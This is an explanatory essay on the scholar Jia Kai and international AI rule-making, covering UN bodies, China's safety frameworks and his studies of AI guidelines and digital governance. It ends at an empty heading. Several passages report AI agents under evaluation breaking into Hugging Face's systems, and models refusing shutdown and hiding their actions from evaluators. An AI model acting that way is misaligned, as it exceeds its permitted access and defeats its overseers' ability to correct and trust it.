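# Jia Kai on global AI governance and international AI rule-making

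## Who Jia Kai is and how international AI rules are made

Jia Kai (贾开) is a Chinese scholar of public policy who studies how governments and international bodies make rules for digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). He works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and signs his English papers as Kai Jia. Much of his research concerns global digital governance, meaning international cooperation and rule-making on the internet, data flows, digital taxes and AI. The two studies he co-wrote that bear most directly on AI are a 2021 comparison of AI guidelines from around the world and a 2022 framework meant to explain why different digital issues come under different international rules. He has also lectured on these questions in China. The Chinese government issued a statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in 2023 and later proposed a new international body,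 the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which was founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

### Career and publications

Jia came to public policy from engineering. According to the Chinese-language CV on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website, he took a first degree in electronics at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then a master's at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He returned to Tsinghua for a doctorate in public management, which he finished in 2017, and spent part of that time at the University of California, Davis, on a Fulbright scholarship. From 2017 to 2023 he taught at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, first as a lecturer and then an associate professor, and in 2023 he moved to Shanghai with tenure.

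Sources differ on Jia's academic rank. A 2025 biography from the University of Hong Kong (HKU) lists him as an associate professor. Shenzhen Daily's *AI's Next Chapter* (2026), a report on a lecture he gave in Shenzhen on June 16, 2026, calls him professor and vice dean of Shanghai Jiao Tong's School of International and Public Affairs. A promotion between the two dates would explain the difference.

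His earlier English papers, several of them with Martin Kenney of UC Davis, are about Chinese platform companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent and their expansion abroad. His Chinese papers on global governance each cover one issue: the internet in 2018, cross-border data flows and digital currency in 2020, digital taxes in 2021, and algorithms in 2022. The 2022 framework, which covers several such issues together, seems to build on those papers. In 2021 he and Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who headed the expert committee behind China's 2019 AI governance principles, published an article comparing how countries handle AI ethics and safety risks. Since 2023 he has led a project for China's National Social Science Fund on global digital governance as a problem of the commons, meaning resources that many parties share, and on what makes countries cooperate or compete over them.

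Jia has published two books, both in Chinese: *Towards a Digital Future* (2022), on new technology and changes in global governance, and *An Internet of Cooperation* (2024). He wrote the second with the legal scholar Hu Ling, whom some of the English biographies leave out. Other Chinese scholars draw on his work. *全球数字治理赤字*, an article on the "deficit" in global digital governance, cites Jia and his co-author Shaowei Chen for the view that the social and political problems of digitalisation, as well as its economic gains, call for cooperation across borders.

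Jia has also taken some part in the rule-making he analyses. HKU says he drafted, alone or with others, several ethical standards for AI governance in China, but it doesn't name them, so his share in any particular standard is hard to judge. According to an English profile from Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2024), he also drafted the report "AI Security as a Global Public Product" for the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai, and helped start two Chinese dialogue networks on AI safety and governance.

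Jia's papers are the firmest evidence of his own opinions, but both of the English studies that matter most here have a co-author, so their claims belong to both people. The main evidence for his recent views is lectures, which are known through other people's reports. The Shenzhen Daily piece attributes some remarks to Jia by name, including that over 70% of programmers will probably keep their jobs, though AI will change how they work, and that factories needed nearly 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors. It attributes the passage on open-source AI and China's proposal to treat AI as an international public good to no one. That passage is probably a summary of what he told the audience, but it is not reliable enough to quote as his words.

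Jia is also easy to confuse with other researchers who publish as Kai Jia, especially since some of them work in computer science and he has a master's degree in computing. The publication list on the university's website is the safest way to check which papers are his, though it ends in 2023. It shows that the papers on air pollution and migrants in Chinese cities, and on environmental inspections, are his, even though they look like mistakes.

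### Soft law, fragmentation and the regime complex

International AI rules can be soft law, meaning guidelines and principles without legal force, or hard law, which is legally binding. In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles, which are soft law. Governments that sign up to them make a political promise that no court can enforce. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is hard law, and companies that break it can be fined.

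Wording passes easily from non-binding texts into binding law, as the OECD's definition of an AI system shows. The 2019 version described a system as working toward "human-defined objectives". In 2023 the OECD changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives", and EU legislators put the new phrase into the AI Act. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the definition into a July 2026 report by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Salvaggio argues that successive revisions have removed the people who design and train these systems from the definition, and that policies built on it will have the same omission. The definition may do less damage than this suggests, since the AI Act explicitly places duties on providers.

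Fragmentation means that international AI rules are divided among many bodies and legal systems that do not fit together. For example, several governments decide which models are powerful enough to need special rules partly by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that South Korea's AI law uses roughly 10²⁶ operations as a reference point, alongside a model's capabilities and social impact, and that a Chinese standards framework has a special tier near the same level. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore above the EU threshold but below the Korean and Chinese ones. The GCSP piece presents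 the thresholds as a rough consensus in the making, which is fair for the unit of measurement but less so for the number.

A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions and rules on one subject, with no single authority above them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources. The AI meetings held in the summer of 2026 are an example, since none of them can overrule another. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists a G7 summit in France where AI executives sat with the leaders, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, all within about six weeks. China held its own World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July.

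Fragmentation is a fault in the rules, whereas a regime complex is an arrangement of institutions. Those institutions can overlap and still have compatible rules, as happened when the EU adopted the OECD's definition. Some Chinese scholars treat a regime complex as a goal. In 2024, the Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making published Gui Changni's article on how to construct one for AI.

### National law, the OECD and standards bodies

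Most binding AI rules come from national governments, the EU and US states. The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on the most capable general-purpose models. South Korea has a framework law. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model's trained parameters, and New York's RAISE Act gives them about 72 hours to report. The US federal government has been less strict. A June 2026 executive order directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release.

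Observers disagree about where AI policy is heading. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao (2026) and a team at Fudan University in Shanghai find that promoting development has become its main theme and that safety has lost ground. They cite the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes and the turn of the Paris and India summits toward innovation and investment. The GCSP piece, from the same month, describes a growing agreement on extreme risks. The two accounts draw mostly on different material, with Yao's team looking at national strategies and summit agendas and the GCSP piece at statutes, draft bills and company frameworks. Several governments have talked mainly about growth and still passed narrow laws on the most dangerous models.

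The OECD makes no binding AI law. It influences AI rules by supplying definitions and principles that others adopt. In 2019 the G20, which, unlike the OECD, has China as a member, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's text. The OECD now offers the UN the same help. In June 2026, ahead of the Global Dialogue, the OECD (2026) filled in a questionnaire that let respondents choose up to four priorities from a list of seven. The list included capacity-building, human rights and the interoperability of different countries' approaches. The OECD said it chose its priorities based on what it could contribute to the themes the Dialogue's chairs had proposed.

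Technical standards bodies work at a lower level, turning general duties into procedures that an engineer or auditor can follow. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, which in 2023 published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Such standards are voluntary, but they can become hard to ignore when legislators give them weight. Under EU law, for example, a company that meets an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. In China, the key committee is TC260, which writes national cybersecurity standards and produced the framework with the special tier for advanced models. The GCSP piece cites TC260's work as one sign that governments are moving toward testing before release. The standards that Jia helped to draft belong somewhere at this technical level.

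### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The case for a UN role is that the UN's members include countries absent from other processes. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the Fudan institute behind Yao's survey, cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body to address this. In September 2024, it recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and that month member states included both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly created them on August 26, 2025, by adopting resolution 79/325 by consensus.

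The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all the UN's regions. It assesses evidence and has no power to make rules. On July 1, 2026, it released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven areas, from the state of the science to the economy, human rights and child safety. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also says that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, went further, saying that science cannot at present guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

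In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body barely a year old, published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published quickly for such a new UN body, and it was unusually blunt in concluding that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably keep such agents under control.

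It is unclear whether governments will keep trusting the panel. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such scientific bodies depend on a fragile balance. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence, and an institution that fails to balance the two loses its authority. Salvaggio's objection to the panel's definition of AI is an early example, since he thinks the wording was meant to be neutral but ended up favoring one political side.

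The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half of the arrangement. The UN's *SAVE THE DATE* notice for the next session describes it as a yearly meeting, open to all member states, where governments exchange practices with companies, civil society and researchers. The first took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. It achieved the broad participation the UN wanted, with more than 3,000 people attending, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

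The written result is thinner. The co-chairs published a summary in September, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they saw. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, and that closing them takes investment and cooperation. The third is that human rights, above all the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone. Governments are unlikely to object to any of these points. The list has almost nothing in common with the agreement among major powers that the GCSP piece describes, which covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and AI systems that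 escape control.

A chairs' summary is also weaker than ordinary soft law because governments have not negotiated its wording. The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", a remark that Joris de Mooij highlights in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The second session, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, has a harder task. On October 16, 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it, with the panel's next annual report as an input. They must also hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priority areas for international AI governance, in time for a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. That would be the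 first text on AI from the Dialogue that governments have agreed on.

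## What the world's AI guidelines leave out

By 2021, governments, companies, charities and universities had published more than 160 sets of AI guidelines, most of them soft law. In *Categorization and eccentricity of AI risks* (2021), Jia and Nan Zhang, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, asked whether these guidelines, taken together, addressed the right risks. They found that the guidelines dealt mostly with harm to individuals and with the far future, and much less with collective risk, which falls on groups, and generational risk, which comes from the technology of the day. They call this imbalance "eccentricity".

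Earlier reviewers had picked guidelines by their own judgement and compared them with one another. That can show where guidelines agree, but finding what they all miss requires checking them against an independent list of risks. Jia and Zhang wrote that without such a list, the guidelines resembled "headless flies".

### Deriving the four pairs

Risk-management researchers usually define risk as the uncertainty of loss and break it into probability and severity. Jia and Zhang split each of these into two parts.

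To assess probability, Jia and Zhang consider the setting and then how the harm happens. A specific risk arises where people already use AI for a clear purpose, so someone can trace the cause and assign responsibility. Their example is a credit-scoring algorithm that discriminates. A general risk arises where nobody yet knows how people will apply AI or what will follow, and their example is a rebellion by advanced AI. AI creates a legal risk when it violates rights or interests that the law already states, and an ethical risk when its effect is informal, such as a shift in public opinion. Jia and Zhang regard legal risk as more certain because the law defines a violation in advance, whereas people may overlook an ethical harm or disagree about whether it is one.

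For severity, "intensity" means how many people a risk affects. Invasion of privacy is an individual risk, while algorithmic bias is a collective one. "Scope" means how long the risk lasts. Generational risks, such as self-driving car accidents, come from current technology, while transgenerational risks, such as the enslavement of humanity, come from advanced AI and could affect future generations.

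None of the four pairs records how badly a risk hurts each person, so a leaked home address and a fatal misdiagnosis would both be classed as individual, generational risks.

The pairs combine into 16 types, and the paper's table has an example of each. Echo chambers, for instance, are a general, ethical, collective and generational risk. Some placements are hard to follow. The table puts job replacement and the "black box" effect (nobody can see how an algorithm reached its result) under transgenerational risk, although both were common worries in 2021. Discrimination is a specific risk in the text but a general one in the table.

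### Coding 1,023 articles

Jia and Zhang took their material from an inventory of AI ethics guidelines that AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, started in 2019 and that excludes laws. They removed guidelines that had no specific articles or no English version, which left 123 guidelines with 1,023 articles. Excluding guidelines without an English version could distort a study of global guidelines, but Jia and Zhang don't list this among the study's limitations. They do acknowledge that the inventory may lack some important texts.

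Two groups of coders trained on 10 guidelines and then worked independently through all 123, answering four questions about each article:

- Does the risk have a specific cause, or is it a general concern?
- Can formal legal rules control it, or must values and ideas guide people instead?
- Does it affect individuals or groups?
- Is it a present reality or an imagined future?

When the groups disagreed, Jia and Zhang discussed the article and decided. They don't report how often this happened, so readers can't tell how much the results depend on their judgement.

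Article 1 of the *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* shows why that matters. An expert committee of the Chinese government issued the norms in September 2021, too late for the study to include them. The article aims to build ethics into the whole life of an AI system, promote fairness and safety, and avoid bias, discrimination and leaks of private information. The coding that follows is only an illustration and does not come from the study.

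- **Specific or general:** general, since the article names no application.
- **Legal or ethical:** legal, since legislators can define discrimination and data leaks and courts can judge them. A coder who went by the document's title might choose ethical.
- **Individual or collective:** privacy is the study's standard example of an individual risk and bias its standard example of a collective one. Collective seems the better answer because bias and discrimination come first, but the article contains both.
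- **Generational or transgenerational:** generational, since all of these problems exist today.

The scheme allows only one answer per pair, so if the coder chooses "individual", the count of collective risks leaves out the article's words about bias.

### The counts

The paper gives these shares for the four main types of author. The bottom row also includes 12 guidelines by others.

| Author | Guidelines | Articles | Specific | Legal | Individual | Generational |
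|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 36 | 354 | 46% | 60% | 75% | 42% |
| Companies | 34 | 224 | 41% | 64% | 61% | 21% |
| Civil society | 27 | 206 | 52% | 55% | 79% | 29% |
| Academia | 14 | 95 | 41% | 57% | 88% | 9% |
| All | 123 | 1,023 | 48% | 59% | 73% | 28% |

The split is fairly even in the two probability pairs but not in the two severity pairs. Only 27% of articles concern collective risk and 28% generational risk. Governments come closest to an even split between present and future, which Jia and Zhang attribute to a relatively realistic attitude. The academic figure of 9% amounts to about nine articles, so it is less dramatic than it looks.

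Companies devoted 39% of their articles to collective risk, more than any other type of author. Jia and Zhang suggest this is because companies see how AI behaves in use, while academics and civil society may lack the technical knowledge. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their complaint that academics and engineers dominated the drafting. They also write that companies would rather present themselves as protecting consumers than collective welfare, but one would expect the opposite from their own table.

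The authors state that the imbalance also differs between countries, but they give no figures by country. They published the list of guidelines and the coding results as an appendix, so another researcher could probably calculate those figures.

The abstract mentions "three gaps and conflicts", which appear in the paper as three recommendations. Policymakers should pay more attention to collective welfare, because bias, echo chambers and polarisation already affect whole groups. Governments and others should teach the public how AI works, since people who don't understand how a risk arises will tend to fear the wrong one. Countries also need a global system for governing AI to replace scattered national and private efforts. Jia and Zhang thought that the UN, the OECD and the G20 could host discussions, but that discussions would not be enough. They wanted a shared way of evaluating guidelines,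 followed by universal supervision and even punishment, which goes well beyond soft law. Jia returned to international rules in his 2022 framework.

### Does a low count mean neglect?

Jia and Zhang conclude that guideline writers "substantially underestimated" collective and generational risks, but their data show only that a minority of articles, 27%, address these risks. Whether that is too few depends on how much of the expected harm from AI comes from collective risks. If they made up a quarter of it, 27% would be about right, and if they made up half, guideline writers would have given them roughly half the attention they deserved. Jia and Zhang start from probability and severity but never estimate either for any risk. In practice they treat an even split as the norm, and nothing in risk management supports that.

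Counting articles also makes the neglect look worse than it was. The average guideline in the sample has eight articles, and more than two of them concern collective risk. Jia and Zhang report that the vast majority of guidelines respond to bias in some way.

The finding about the future is even less reliable. They report that 72% of articles concern transgenerational risk, which they associate with "super-AI". Yet the topics they found most often were transparency, bias, privacy, accountability, autonomy, robustness and jobs, and none of these requires a super-AI. The most likely explanation is the table of examples. If the coders followed it and counted opaque algorithms, reduced autonomy and lost jobs as transgenerational risks, much of the 72% consists of present-day concerns.

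The authors defend the framework by arguing that probability and severity are so well established, and so broad, that most other perspectives fit inside them. They test this on a cultural difference that other scholars had described, between a Chinese emphasis on the group and a Western emphasis on the individual, and note that it fits the individual–collective pair. This proves little, because any risk can be classed as affecting individuals or groups. Elsewhere they are more modest, admitting that other frameworks are possible and offering theirs as a starting point.

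The paper also argues, more convincingly, that collective risk is important because the harm had already begun. It cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues on racial bias in an algorithm used to manage patients' health. Such cases show that collective harms were real in 2021, but not that they were larger than the privacy harms the guidelines focused on.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative later scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how fully each covers 24 kinds of risk, which is more informative than counting articles. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) then starts to supply the missing half of the comparison by setting those scores against a separate measure of how vulnerable each sector of the economy is.

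The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead judges how severe and urgent different risks are, using safety tests, incident records and expert opinion. It finds crime and misuse, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing, because they have already caused considerable harm. All three come from present technology and at least the last two largely affect groups, so Jia and Zhang's priorities hold up fairly well on this measure. Their impatience with long-term risk does not, because the World Internet Conference also recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before release wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

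The study is now best read as history. Jia and Zhang submitted it on December 31, 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT, and wrote that advanced AI was "far from possible" and that it might be inappropriate to steer the discussion toward "fictional objects". In 2020 a coder would surely have classified an article about AI agents breaking out of a test as concerning an imagined future, but since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the same article describes the present. Jia and Zhang hoped that others would repeat the exercise on newer guidelines. Anyone who does will first have to redraw the line between generational and transgenerational risk.

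### China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

On September 15, 2025, the Chinese standards committee TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a year after version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe it as the joint work of regulators, research labs, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei, guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. It isn't binding, but TC260 took only four months to turn version 1.0 into a draft plan for technical standards. Version 1.0 was meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but Sheehan and Singer judge that version 2.0 is mainly for a domestic audience.

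The framework covers the risks that Jia and Zhang found missing. Version 1.0 divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. Version 2.0 adds a third class, "derivative" risks to society at large. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists job replacement, pressure on energy and other resources, amplified bias and threats to education among them. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the framework's forecast of "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor" and reports its concern about users who become emotionally dependent on humanlike AI. Most of these risks are collective, and nearly all come from technology already in use.

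The first version covered some of this. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) shows that version 1.0 listed social discrimination and "information cocoons", a Chinese term for echo chambers. That version also had a vague line about changing views of employment. The 2025 version gave these subjects more room and their own heading.

They made that room without cutting back on risks from the distant future, though Jia and Zhang might have preferred such cuts. The same class of derivative risks includes the possibility that AI will one day copy itself, become self-aware and start "vying with humanity for control", in words Jiang quotes. Version 2.0 also deals at length with terrorists who might use AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

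Still, being on the list does not prove that a risk gets attention, in 2025 or in 2021. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, with discrimination and effects on jobs as secondary concerns, and they expect the emphasis on content to continue. Unlike the 2021 study, the framework includes a five-level scale, from low to extremely serious risk. Regulators are supposed to rate each AI application on it by its purpose, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. However, the scale grades individual applications and does not rank types of harm, such as lost jobs and leaked data, against each other.

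TC260 has since replaced version 2.0 with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which still covers the derivative risks and algorithmic bias and adds a section on AI agents. It also reports that models have refused to shut down, hidden their actions from evaluators and broken into real systems. This version is also voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to judge companies against it during inspections.

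## Why digital issues come under different international rules

After the guideline study, Jia turned from the content of AI rules to how countries make rules for digital technology in general. Jia wrote *Global digital governance* (2022) with Shaowei Chen, a public administration scholar at Hunan University. They ask why international conflict over digital technology grew so sharply in recent years, after decades in which networks crossed borders without much trouble, and why governments handle the internet, digital taxes and cross-border data so differently. They explain the timing of the conflict with a history of the laws on internet platforms, and the differences between issues with a model that sorts them by three questions.

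### From safe harbour to "techlash"

In the 1990s, American courts disagreed about whether an online service was responsible for what its users posted. A federal court cleared CompuServe in 1991 because it hadn't reviewed the material, while a New York court held Prodigy liable in 1995 because it moderated its message boards. Congress resolved the disagreement in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's content. A year later, in *Zeran v. America Online*, a federal appeals court ruled that this protection holds even when the platform has been told that a post is unlawful.

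Copyright came under a separate law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It protects a platform only if the platform does not know of the infringement, does not profit directly from it, and removes material when notified. The EU's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 followed this model but extended it to all unlawful content, including defamation.

Supporters of these "safe harbours" argued that they encouraged innovation and protected free speech, since a platform liable for its users' posts would delete lawful ones to be safe. Jia and Chen call the laws a "policy choice" whose burden fell on copyright holders and people who had been defamed. They consider it a reasonable choice for the 1990s, when platforms were small.

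Twenty years later the platforms had grown large. Jia and Chen cite figures from The Economist showing that Facebook and Google supplied nearly 80% of news publishers' referral traffic and that Amazon had some 40% of American online commerce. Companies of that size could shut out newcomers and decide what people saw, which undercut both arguments for protecting them. The backlash became known as the "techlash". Brookings' *Techlash continues to batter technology sector* reports that trust in the technology sector fell from 78% in 2012 to 57% in 2021 in the United States, and from 77% to 68% globally. Jia and Chen took the American numbers from it.

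Regulation followed the techlash, and Jia and Chen's main European examples are the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. They attribute special rules for "gatekeeper" platforms and fines of up to 10% of global sales to the two laws jointly, but both provisions belong to the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Services Act caps fines at 6%. It also kept the safe harbour, the liability exemptions dating from 2000, and added new duties, so the change in Europe was less of a reversal than Jia and Chen suggest.

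Falling trust also explains less than they claim. The conflicts over data and tax both escalated in 2013, near the start of the decline, when Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance and the OECD began its project on corporate tax avoidance. Governments had security and revenue reasons to act, regardless of what the public thought of Google. By 2025 global trust in the sector was back at 76%, according to Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), though Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that it has since fallen three points. The same Edelman survey found that 72% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, against 32% of Americans, yet China issued binding rules on generative AI as early as July 2023.

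### Three questions about each issue

Jia and Chen base their model on a proposal by Xue Lan (Jia's co-author on AI ethics) and Yu Hanzhi to analyse global governance by issue, actor and mechanism. For each of the three, they add a choice between two answers.

A global commons is a resource that people in many countries share. In Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" (1968), each herder gains by adding another animal to a shared pasture, and together they ruin it. In 1986, Carol Rose described the opposite, a "comedy", in which a shared resource gains value as more people use it. Computer networks are an example because each new network can connect with all the existing ones, which makes the whole more useful to everyone on it. Ten networks can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190.

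Jia and Chen also count "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies as tragedies. These policies benefit one country at others' expense and leave the world worse off overall. Calling them tragedies stretches the idea, since a tax haven takes revenue from other governments but doesn't deplete a shared resource. The incentive is similar, though, because each country does better by defecting while the others cooperate.

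**Is power among the actors centralized or decentralized?** Power is centralized if a few actors can largely decide the agreement, and decentralized if actors have different strengths and need one another. These strengths include resources, information and what the paper calls "legacy", which probably means legitimacy. The actors need not be states. Engineers ran the early internet, and large platforms later gained much of the power over it.

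The mechanism for making rules can be technocratic or democratic. Technocracy gives people with technical expertise priority in deciding, which is efficient but can neglect values and leave people unrepresented. "Democracy" here means negotiation and compromise rather than elections, so a bargain between two authoritarian governments would count. This process includes more parties but takes longer.

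The three choices allow eight combinations. The paper places these issues among them:

| Issue | Commons | Power | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet before Snowden | Comedy | Decentralized | Technocracy |
| Internet after Snowden | Tragedy | Decentralized | Technocracy |
| Digital tax | Tragedy | Decentralized | Democracy |
| Cross-border data flows | Tragedy | Centralized | Democracy |
| AI | Comedy | Decentralized | Democracy |
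| Digital platforms | Comedy | Centralized | Democracy |

Only the internet, digital tax and data flows get case studies. No issue combines centralized power with technocracy.

### The internet

Internet governance mainly aims to keep the world's networks connected. Each country that adopts the common protocols benefits without making the others worse off, so Jia and Chen class the early internet as a comedy. As evidence on power and mechanism, they use the management of domain names, the addresses by which people find websites. Scientists ran this system at first. According to the paper, they resisted when the US government tried to take back control, and set up ICANN, a private non-profit body, to run it. This account leaves out that the US Commerce Department had itself called for such a body in 1998 and then supervised it under contract.

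After Snowden's disclosures, other countries challenged US supervision of ICANN and threatened to leave the network. Jia and Chen conclude that the comedy had become a tragedy, because staying connected now exposed a country to American spying. In 2016 the US government gave up its supervision, on terms that also limited other governments' influence over ICANN. Jia and Chen infer that this preserved, and even strengthened, decentralized power and rule by experts.

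Their change of label is doubtful because new users still made the network more valuable after 2013, and a country that quit would have lost that value. The disclosures instead changed how other governments saw American power, which belongs under the question about actors.

### Digital tax

Under the traditional "nexus rule", a country could tax a foreign company only if the company had a physical establishment there, so a firm could sell online to millions of people in the country and owe the government little tax. Digital companies could also move profits to low-tax countries by transferring intellectual property. Any country that kept its rate low while others raised theirs would attract those profits, so Jia and Chen class digital tax as a tragedy with a race to the bottom. They call power decentralized because every state sets its own taxes and even a small state can become a loophole.

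Jia and Chen still thought countries could cooperate. In 2016 the OECD opened its tax talks to non-members, and by 2021 about 140 countries were taking part in a two-pillar plan. Pillar One would let countries tax some of the largest companies' profits even if those companies had no local office, and Pillar Two sets a minimum rate of 15%. OECD experts designed the plan, but Jia and Chen class the mechanism as democracy because the plan's fate depended on bargaining between low-tax countries and the rest, and between the United States and everyone else. They saw a "promising future" for the mechanism.

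That was half right. Negotiators published a draft treaty for Pillar One in October 2023 but missed their June 2024 deadline, and the chance to settle digital tax disputes this way seems to have passed, according to the Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement*. Pillar Two began to apply in 2024. In January 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the talks agreed on a further package, which the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* presents as a landmark. The US Treasury says the package exempts US-headquartered companies from Pillar Two, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD finalizes deal on global minimum tax with US carveout*.

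Governments that would rather tax digital services on their own also face American pressure. In June 2026 President Trump threatened them with an immediate 100% tariff, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. In November the State Department rejected any EU-wide digital services tax, and Kitson (2026), in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, notes that Ireland also opposes one. Jia and Chen had named Ireland as an opponent of the earlier European plan.

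These events make "decentralized" look wrong, or at least incomplete. Many small countries can undermine a tax deal, as Jia and Chen said, but one large country was able to rewrite it, which fits their definition of centralized power. Their model doesn't allow an issue to be both centralized and decentralized.

### Cross-border data flows

A country that keeps its data at home protects its security and can still benefit from other countries' openness. Each country therefore does best by restricting its own data while others don't, which is why Jia and Chen class data flows as a tragedy.

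Countries found two ways to handle differences between their privacy laws. They can make their laws alike, as Japan did by moving its rules closer to the EU's, or they can keep different laws and recognise each other's protection as good enough. The Safe Harbor agreement of 2000 took the second approach. American companies promised to follow European privacy principles, and the US Federal Trade Commission enforced the promise. Both approaches depended on a few powerful economies, so Jia and Chen describe power in this area as centralized.

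Jia and Chen use the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka to show how digital issues come under different international rules. The EU, the United States, China and Japan endorsed "Data Free Flow with Trust" there, but India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign. Their objections were political and economic, not technical. Jia and Chen infer that negotiation matters more than engineering on this issue, even though engineers are developing ways to use data without exposing it.

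The EU's top court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor agreement in 2020. Neither mechanism, standard-setting by technical experts or negotiation, describes these rulings, because the judges were enforcing fundamental rights. That is a serious gap in a model of international rules, especially for AI, where courts will have to interpret laws such as the EU's AI Act.

### Applying the questions to AI safety tests

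Jia and Chen justify their three answers for AI in only two sentences. They write that countries everywhere face AI's challenges, that no single actor can dominate, and that the goal is binding rules, which need political agreement. The first point doesn't show that AI is a comedy, because countries everywhere also face tax avoidance.

The questions can be answered more specifically for a narrower subject, such as a hypothetical effort by governments to agree on standards for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before release. The answers below are an illustration and do not come from the paper.

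- **Issue:** the test methods are a comedy. The more countries use the same test, the easier it is to compare results, and a developer need not repeat the work for each market. Enforcement is closer to a tragedy, since a country that lets its companies skip the tests gets products out sooner and still benefits from everyone else's caution.
- **Actor:** power is fairly centralized, because a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable models and control access to them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken that control.
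- **Mechanism:** experts can judge whether a test measures what it should. How much danger is acceptable, and who may stop a release, are political decisions.

Writing AI safety tests therefore resembles rule-making for the early internet, while making everyone obey the results resembles negotiating digital tax. Governments could reasonably start with the test methods and expect a much harder negotiation over enforcement.

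Jia reached a similar view that same year by a different argument. In *算法全球治理*, Jia, Zhao Jing and Zhou Kedi (2022) sort the international problems of algorithms by how much they depend on data and by whether private, collective or global public interests are at stake. They expect agreement to be hardest where national security is involved, as with export controls on core technology, and easier on shared resources such as open databases, so they advise starting with shared resources. Test methods could be one such resource. Governments will probably be slower to share detailed results on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because those would be a security matter.

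### Prediction or description?

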